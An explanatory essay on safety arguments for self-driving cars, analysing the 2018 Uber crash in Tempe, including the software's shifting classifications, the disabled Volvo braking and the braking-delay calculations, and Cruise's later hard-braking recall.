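# Safety arguments for self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise crashes

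## What is a safety argument for a self-driving car?

A safety argument for a self-driving car is the reasoning that connects evidence about the car, such as test results, to the claim that it is safe enough to use on public roads. Every developer that puts such a car on the road relies on one, even if nobody has written it down. Two crashes in the United States, five years apart, exposed weaknesses in the safety arguments of Uber and Cruise.

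At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself hit a woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The woman died at the scene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main public record.

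At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise described her injuries as serious, and Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that she survived. The fullest public account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator. It includes an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

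The Tempe car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which the ride-hailing company Uber set up in 2015 to develop an automated vehicle. By 2018 ATG employed more than 1,000 people. Its Tempe centre had 40 test vehicles and employed 254 people to ride in them and monitor the software. Uber was using the cars to test the system and collect data to improve it, and they were not carrying passengers at that time. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer.

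Cruise was further along than Uber. It started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) acquired it in 2016. In September 2021 it opened a ride-hailing service in the city with no one at the wheel, and in June 2022 it began charging for rides. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Because the companies were at different stages, Uber needed to argue that it could safely test an unfinished system with a person ready to take over, while Cruise needed to argue that its cars were safe without that person.

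### How the car drives

Both cars had an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Driver assistance, such as lane-keeping or automatic emergency braking, instead helps a human driver who remains responsible throughout. The engineering body SAE International ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and an ADS is any system at Level 3 or above. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4, where the car needs no human backup as long as it stays within set limits.

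A self-driving system continually repeats a series of steps. In Uber's 2018 system, which the NTSB described in unusual detail, the first step was sensing. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances with laser pulses, to a range of more than 100 metres. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, out to 180 metres, and eleven cameras covered every direction around the car. The software combined the data into a constantly updated model of the surroundings.

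The software next classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it could not identify the object. It also tracked each object by linking successive detections of it, and used this history to calculate the object's speed and heading.

Uber's software then predicted each object's path from its tracking history and a "goal", the usual aim of that type of object in that place. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of continuing along the lane. The software gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as standing still.

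The software used the predictions to plan the car's movement and to brake. The plan started as a route on a detailed map, and the software adjusted speed or steering wherever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. Most adjustments were gentle, but for emergencies a developer has to decide how hard the software may brake and how strong the evidence of a hazard must be first.

An error early in this chain affects the steps that follow. If the car wrongly predicts that a person will stay out of its lane, it will not brake for them, however good its brakes are.

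Developers usually train the classifying step by running a neural network on a very large set of labelled images or lidar scans and adjusting it until it sorts new ones well. Prediction is often learned too. Exponent's engineers wrote, in the report that Cruise filed, that the San Francisco car used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move. Planning and braking have more often followed rules that engineers write by hand, although some newer systems learn these as well. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and compare it with a requirement, but nobody can read a trained network that way, so a safety argument for a trained network has to rest mostly on the data and the tests.

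### Where it may drive, and who is watching

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer intends a system to drive. In Tempe, Uber's ODD covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads, but not highways, at speeds up to 45 mph. It excluded heavy rain and snow but set no limit on lighting, so the cars could drive at night. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping the car out of heavy rain.

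That person was the vehicle operator, whom many companies call a safety driver. Uber's procedures required operators to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control when there was a risk of collision. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

In driverless operation, nobody is in the car to take over. Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona who could connect to a car's video and audio and advise it, but no one supervised the cars continuously from a distance. A driverless car therefore needs to be able to stop on its own when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition (MRC). Koopman (2024) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, some other action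 might well carry less risk.

### Claim, argument and evidence

No evidence could support a developer's claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, because a person can always step out too close for any car to stop. A careful engineer would narrow the claim to pedestrians who come into view early enough for the car to stop, and to conditions inside the car's operational design domain (ODD). The narrower claim can then be divided into smaller claims about each driving step.

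| Supporting claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect the person far enough ahead, by day and by night | Measured detection distances, including for people in dark clothing |
| The software classifies her as a pedestrian and keeps track of her | Error rates on recordings kept out of training, including people pushing bicycles |
| The software predicts that she may walk into the car's lane | Predicted paths set against the real paths of people who crossed away from crosswalks |
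| The plan gives way to her in time | Simulated crossings at many speeds and angles |
| The brakes stop the car in the distance left | Track tests on wet and dry roads |

The argument is the reason for believing that these claims, if they are all true, are enough to establish the main one.

Parts of a safety argument are arithmetic. Uber limited its software to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop once it starts braking. The lidar's range was more than twice that, so the argument looks sound on sensing and braking.

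The way Uber's software predicted pedestrians' movements is enough to defeat the safety argument. The NTSB found that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the way a person was moving, but only while it detected the person continuously and kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The claim about prediction therefore depended on the claim about classification, and an unstable classification could invalidate both. Neither a longer-range lidar nor a million miles of driving past people who used crosswalks would fix this. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this.

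Uber also argued that the operator would brake if the software failed. This argument holds only if the operator is looking at the road, can recognise that the software has made a mistake, and has time to act. These claims need evidence about people rather than software, such as how long someone can stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails.

Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, described some common ways developers try to support safety claims: conformance to a safety standard that predates autonomy, a record of earlier use, road testing, simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification). All of them could miss the defeating fact in the pedestrian example. For instance, a proof covers only what the specification includes, and a simulation leaves out any behaviour that nobody thought to put into it.

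### Argument, case, framework and report

People in the industry use several similar terms for different things. A safety argument may exist only as shared assumptions. In March 2018, for example, Uber had reasons for thinking its testing was acceptable, but the NTSB found that its self-driving unit, ATG, had no formal safety plan.

A safety case is a written safety argument with its structure laid out and its evidence attached. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a particular system is safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. Because the surroundings are part of the case, one written for a car at 45 mph on mapped streets in Tempe would not cover the same car on a highway. Companies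 have generally kept their complete cases for commercial robotaxis private, but researchers have published smaller ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, which covers a small fraction of what an automated driving system has to do.

A safety case framework sets out the claims that a case must support, without the evidence, so a framework can be excellent before anyone has shown that any of its claims is true of an actual car. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues contains something close to this, which they call a pattern. It is a reusable argument, with the types of evidence it needs, that a developer fills in for a particular system. The pattern starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Beneath it are a claim about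 operation within the defined conditions and another about what happens when the system is outside them. Safety within the conditions depends on the developer having dealt with every hazardous scenario, and the pattern requires a separate argument that the list of scenarios is good enough. If "person crossing in the middle of the block" is missing from the list, a developer could meet every requirement derived from it and still have an unsafe car. The pattern doesn't specify what counts as "sufficiently safe", so the developer has to define and defend it.

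A safety report is a public description of a company's approach to safety. In the United States it usually takes the form of a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, issued guidance in 2017 that invited developers to write VSSAs and listed 12 topics, including the ODD and validation methods. No law requires a VSSA, and under the guidance NHTSA does not approve those it receives. ATG published a self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the Tempe crash. Cruise published a safety report in November 2022, the year before its own crash. A safety report may describe good practices accurately without giving an outsider enough evidence to check whether the car is safe.

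### Who oversees self-driving cars in the United States

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are minimum requirements for new vehicles and their equipment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as compliant, and no federal inspector approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can enforce the standards afterwards and act against safety defects, for example through a recall.

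The standards were developed for cars with human drivers and mostly concern equipment. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a federal proposal to drop one such requirement, the brake pedal, for cars with higher levels of automation. When the NTSB finished its Tempe investigation in November 2019, NHTSA had no standard for how self-driving software drives. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the Trump administration was working in July 2026 on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

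States license drivers and regulate how vehicles operate, including tests of automated ones, and their rules differ widely. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission before testing. In California, Cruise needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides.

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules and does not assign fault or legal liability. After the Uber crash in Tempe, it recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit self-assessment reports, and that NHTSA evaluate those reports. NHTSA was free to decline, and the reports are still voluntary.

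Cruise itself hired the firms that investigated the San Francisco crash in detail, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators who had accused Cruise of withholding facts. Neither firm's investigation covered Cruise's wider safety practices. Koopman later used their timelines and measurements to draw engineering lessons from the crash, which neither firm had set out to do.

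## Why did the Uber test vehicle not stop for the pedestrian in Tempe?

The car did not stop because its software spent more than four seconds predicting that Elaine Herzberg, the woman who died, would stay out of its way, and because the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down that whole time. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was about 350 feet ahead. No part of the car was broken, and its software reported no faults on the trip.

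### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber gave the NTSB the system's data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Investigators used them to list every change in how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
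| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
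| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the median on the left towards the right side of the road, and the car was in the right of two through lanes. 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane. The software classified her as a vehicle and predicted that she would continue along that lane. Over the next second or so, it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then settled on "bicycle", which it also predicted would follow the left lane.

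At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had gone back to classifying her as "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later there was no room to pass, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It was designed to then delay braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph rather than 45 mainly because it was already slowing for a right turn at the next intersection.

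### Why the predictions were wrong

The software predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and the goal the software had assigned to it, but three features of the design made these predictions unreliable for a pedestrian like Herzberg.

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software treated a reclassified object as stationary until more readings came in. This happened at 4.2 seconds before impact, at 2.6 seconds and several times in between. The sensors kept detecting Herzberg as she crossed the road, but after each reclassification the software had to predict her path without her earlier positions.

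The software treated "other" objects as stationary, so it did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. But "other" only meant that the software had failed to identify the object, which is no reason to assume that the object will stay still, as a traffic cone would.

The system also assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which was a poor fit for this road. A count on one day in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians along a stretch of this part of Mill Avenue with no sidewalks. The median had signs prohibiting crossing, but also a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

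It is less clear how much the crosswalk rule mattered that night. In one passage, the NTSB says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another, it finds that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. The timeline fits the second account better, and the rule may not have applied, since the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Investigators also did not establish why the classification kept changing, noting only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

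A steadier classification might not have been enough either. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified her as a bicycle and was again building a record of her positions, but it kept predicting that she would follow the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed the evidence that she was moving sideways. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the software never correctly predicted her goal, either as a jaywalking pedestrian or as a cyclist.

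Engineers call this kind of flaw a functional insufficiency, a design limit that causes harm even though no part is broken. Vasquez inspected the car before she set out, and investigators examined it after the crash and found no defects. Neither inspection could have found a bad rule for predicting paths. The rules were still in place after Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The operator as the safeguard

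The way Uber tested its cars implies the argument that they could use public roads at up to 45 mph because an attentive operator would catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB accepted that errors are a normal part of developing such a system, and asked what Uber had done to protect people from them.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. When the sensors first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a long curve near a highway overpass, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. Tests at the site showed that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the sensors' first detection, and it summarised this as 2 to 4 seconds. The 1.9-second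 figure seems conservative, because a car braking that hard needs only about 70 feet to stop, which would have left the driver a little over 2.5 seconds after the curve to start braking.

It is more debatable whether a driver would have seen Herzberg in time. She appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. However, the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone. *Death By Uber 4*, Green's essay on the psychology of the crash, concludes that some normal drivers would not have avoided Herzberg.

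Supervising software also differs from driving. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead brakes, but an operator may wait to see whether the software will brake first. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. Any such wait uses up part of the 2 to 4 seconds.

The software did not alert the operator in time for her to prevent the crash. METRO Magazine, covering the investigators' preliminary findings, reported that Uber relied on the operator to intervene but had not designed the system to alert her. The final report does record an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had responded to an earlier alert, taking control three seconds after the software sounded it while disengaging, nineteen minutes before the crash. Green argues that the software should have alerted her about five seconds before the crash, when it could not identify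 the object ahead. That might have saved Herzberg, although operators could soon learn to ignore the alerts if the system sounded one for every unidentified object.

Uber's argument therefore depended on an operator who watched the road continuously without prompting, and Vasquez did not. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

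Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show for the entire trip. Sperling (2018) reported that the show was *The Voice*, on Hulu, and that Vasquez appeared to smirk or laugh at times while looking down. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

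The cabin camera did not capture what the operator was looking at, so the streaming records prove that the show was playing but not that she was watching it each time she looked away. This matters for judging her conduct, but much less for Uber's safety argument, because her eyes were off the road either way.

### Why operators stop watching

Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor an automated system poorly once they rely on it. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. It usually develops because the system rarely fails, and people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

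As the software improves, the operator becomes less likely to catch its next mistake. This is a serious problem for Uber's argument, which treats the software and the operator as separate safeguards. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report on the Tempe crash, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem." Uber could have known about this problem from the NTSB's 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, which included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in its finding of probable cause.

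That same year, Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, the person best placed to notice when the driver stopped watching. Until then, one operator had sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while a colleague in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It said that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training in the passenger seat, began working alone on 25 October.

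The NTSB agreed that the tablet made recording easier, but found that the lone operator still had more to do than before and now had to look away from the road to do it. The car also no longer carried a second person who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the operator to pay attention. Streaming a television show for 40 minutes, as the operator did, would have been much harder with a colleague in the next seat. Supervisors could have made up for some of this by reviewing video from the cabin cameras, but they rarely did. Landsberg thought that Uber's managers had become complacent too, because they dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

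### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver, and brake if the driver did not respond. Uber set up its cars so that this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo both said this was because the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

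After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the event, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

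Tests by outside bodies support the general result. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. At speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the Uber car was going, the S90 avoided an adult crossing the road. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, recreated the real event more closely by driving a 2017 XC90 on a closed course, at the Uber car's speed, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

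City Safety's pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. This is one reason for caution about whether the system would have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Even the warning alone could have helped, since it would have sounded about a second and a half before Vasquez looked up.

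The main difference between City Safety and Uber's software is that City Safety would have braked straight away. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's simulated braking began.

By December 2018 Uber had solved both problems that had led it to switch City Safety off. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority when both tried to brake. The conflict was real, but engineers needed no more than nine months to remove it. Until then, Uber relied on the attention of the only person in the car to prevent a collision whenever its software failed to predict one.

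### Probable cause and the prosecution

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired. Tests had found methamphetamine in her blood.

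Green calls this conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". The investigators accepted that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and that Uber had given Vasquez that task, yet they named her lapse the probable cause. Uber had far more time and money than she did to prevent the crash. Green suspects that safety agencies reserve "probable cause" for whatever happened last before an accident and call anything earlier a contributing factor. The NTSB report does not define the term, so this is an inference. Green also considers Herzberg's own behaviour a prime cause.

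The official order of causes has some merit. Nobody can keep their mind from wandering for hours, but Vasquez had a television show playing on her phone, and Uber prohibited phone use in the car. The NTSB regarded her 26.5-second look away from the road as a deliberate distraction. Still, if her lapse was typical, Uber should have expected it, and a different operator would not have made the safety argument sound. The NTSB's recommendations are consistent with this view, since all six went to organisations: the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber. The agency's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), repeated the finding about Vasquez in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony for a Senate hearing. In a passage about partly automated cars, he also wrote that "drivers are poor at monitoring automation".

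Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, who was handling the case for Maricopa County, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The offence was a felony, but the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it sent her out without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when", NHPR reported.

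### Uber's later software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. By then Uber had changed how the software predicted paths, so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object and could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk.

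When investigators asked whether these changes would have made a difference in Tempe, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 290 feet away. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her.

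Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers had known for months what had gone wrong, so success here is weaker evidence than success in situations they had not studied. The new version also included other changes and identified Herzberg correctly from early on. The simulation therefore does little to test whether the software could predict where a person was going while still unsure what she was, which the car could not do in March 2018.

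## Why would a developer stop a car from braking hard?

A car that brakes hard for no good reason can cause a crash. The driver behind may not react in time, and the jolt can injure passengers. When the software detects a hazard that isn't there, engineers call it a false positive, or false alarm. Uber said it used action suppression, a one-second delay between when its software detected an emergency and when it could brake, because of false alarms.

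If a developer sets the software to brake on slight evidence, the car will miss few hazards but will often brake for shadows and plastic bags. Requiring strong evidence makes the ride smoother, though the car will sometimes brake too late. Better sensors and software reduce both errors, but with any given detector, reducing one increases the other.

Uber had some reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. The NTSB report lists 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in which Uber's software was driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Some of the test cars may have stopped for a good reason, so the count does not show how often needless braking was to blame. The test car struck something in only two cases, a bent post and a parked car, and it had never hit a pedestrian. Those 18 months of crashes were a poor basis for weighing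 needless braking against failing to brake for a pedestrian, because the second error is much rarer and much worse. Anyone judging from them could have concluded that Uber's cars braked too much.

### The mathematics of false alarms

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to brake. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, given what the sensors have detected. Let *F* be the cost of braking for nothing and *M* the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected cost of not braking is *pM*. The car should brake when the second is larger, which works out as:

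*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.1%. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is nearly 5%.

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the software checks the road ahead a million times, and 10 of those checks involve a real emergency. The detector catches 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the other checks. It will give about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The car should still brake at every alarm if missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, and ignore every alarm if it is 20 times as bad, but no developer would be happy with either policy.

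The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to check again before braking. If the errors in a second check were independent of those in the first, and the car braked only when both raised an alarm, the example would leave about 10 true alarms and one false one. This is the best argument for a short delay like Uber's. However, consecutive readings from the same sensors are rarely independent, since a shadow that causes a false alarm once will probably cause another a moment later. The car also keeps moving while it waits, and at 43 mph it covers 63 feet in one second.

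This rule measures a miss by the harm that braking would have prevented, which depends on how well the car can brake. If braking would barely change the speed of a collision, it would prevent little harm. But a collision at 20 mph is far less dangerous than one at 40, so the rule can favour hard braking even when the car cannot stop in time.

### Uber's rules for emergencies

The software limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.71 g). It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). A low jerk limit makes the ride smoother, but the car takes longer to reach full braking.

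The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. It then followed a fixed procedure:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this time, but the software did not alert her that the second had begun.
2. If the hazard was still there after the second, and braking within the limits could avoid a collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
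3. If braking within the limits could not avoid a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake fully just to make the impact less severe.

The second step could help only if the hazard had moved or was less serious than it first seemed. An emergency was, by definition, a situation that already needed more braking than the software could use, and after another second of driving towards the hazard, the car would normally need even more. If a person stayed in the car's path, the software could only slow the car gently.

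That left emergency braking to the operator, who might see a pedestrian and wait for the software to brake. An alert at the start of the one-second delay could have prompted the operator to act. It would probably not have helped Vasquez, who had needed three seconds to respond to an earlier alert.

The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, which is bound to make errors. But it objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It also noted that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety, the Volvo system that Uber had switched off.

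Even so, one second was a long time to check a detection. The entries in the NTSB's timeline are as little as a tenth of a second apart, which suggests the software could have compared several readings in much less time.

### What harder braking would have done in Tempe

Classification failures kept the software from detecting the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. These figures allow an idealised calculation of what would have happened if the car had braked at once, assuming that its brakes responded without delay and that it was not already slowing.

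While the deceleration builds up at a steady jerk *j*, a car with starting speed *v*₀ loses *jt*²/2 of its speed in *t* seconds and covers *v*₀*t* − *jt*³/6. Under Uber's limits, the deceleration would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car would reach the point of impact after 1.24 seconds. By then it would have slowed by only 3.8 metres per second, to 15.5 metres per second, or about 35 mph.

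With a higher jerk limit, the car reaches its maximum deceleration *a* sooner. After that, its speed follows *v*² = *v*₁² − 2*ad*, where *v*₁ is its speed when it reaches the maximum and *d* is the distance it covers from then. The same method gives the other results below. Uber adopted the 20 m/s³ limit after the crash, and the Tempe police calculated that the car could achieve an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road.

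| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: suppression, then a gradual slowdown | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Up to 0.92 g, with jerk of 20 m/s³ | About 15 mph |
| 0.92 g from the first instant | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the car's speed when it hit Herzberg by only about 4 mph. Raising the jerk limit as well would have reduced it by another 12 mph, leaving the car with about a third of the energy it actually had at impact.

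Removing only the delay might not have achieved even the first 4 mph. Stopping in 22.3 metres required a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above the car's limit, so the software would have treated the crash as unavoidable and started the gradual slowdown. To stop the car within its limits, the software would have had to detect the emergency about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that Herzberg would follow the left lane.

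Real brakes take time to respond, and at this speed the car travels almost 2 metres every tenth of a second. That is enough to turn the result in the last row of the table into a low-speed collision. On the other hand, the car was already slowing gently for its turn, which would lower the 35 mph figure by about 4 mph and the 23 mph figure by about 2 mph. Herzberg was also still walking, and with the higher jerk limit the car would have arrived about a quarter of a second later, in which time a person walks roughly a foot.

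Smooth braking had little value on that trip. The test cars carried no passengers, so the operator was the only person on board who could benefit from it. A driver close behind would also have benefited, but a car can check for a vehicle close behind before it brakes.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effects as it went, and then removed the period entirely. It also let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the car braked hard for false alarms no more often than before.

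This is encouraging, but Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. At 25 mph, the software can therefore wait until an object is closer and easier to identify before deciding whether to brake. This makes Uber's result weak evidence about how many false alarms the same software would have produced at the speeds Uber used in Tempe.

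### Hard braking in Cruise's cars

Cruise later had the opposite problem. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars braked too hard or became stuck in the road. It had received three reports of vehicles rear-ending Cruise cars that had braked hard as someone approached quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) notes that a safety driver was at the wheel in all three. A safety driver can brake when the software fails to, but has little chance of preventing a sudden stop.

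NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed its investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists. NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total can't be used to calculate a rate of false alarms.

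In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars in the United States. It gave three causes for the unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind.
- The sensors became less precise because the other road user was so close.
- The software reacted wrongly to a risk ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

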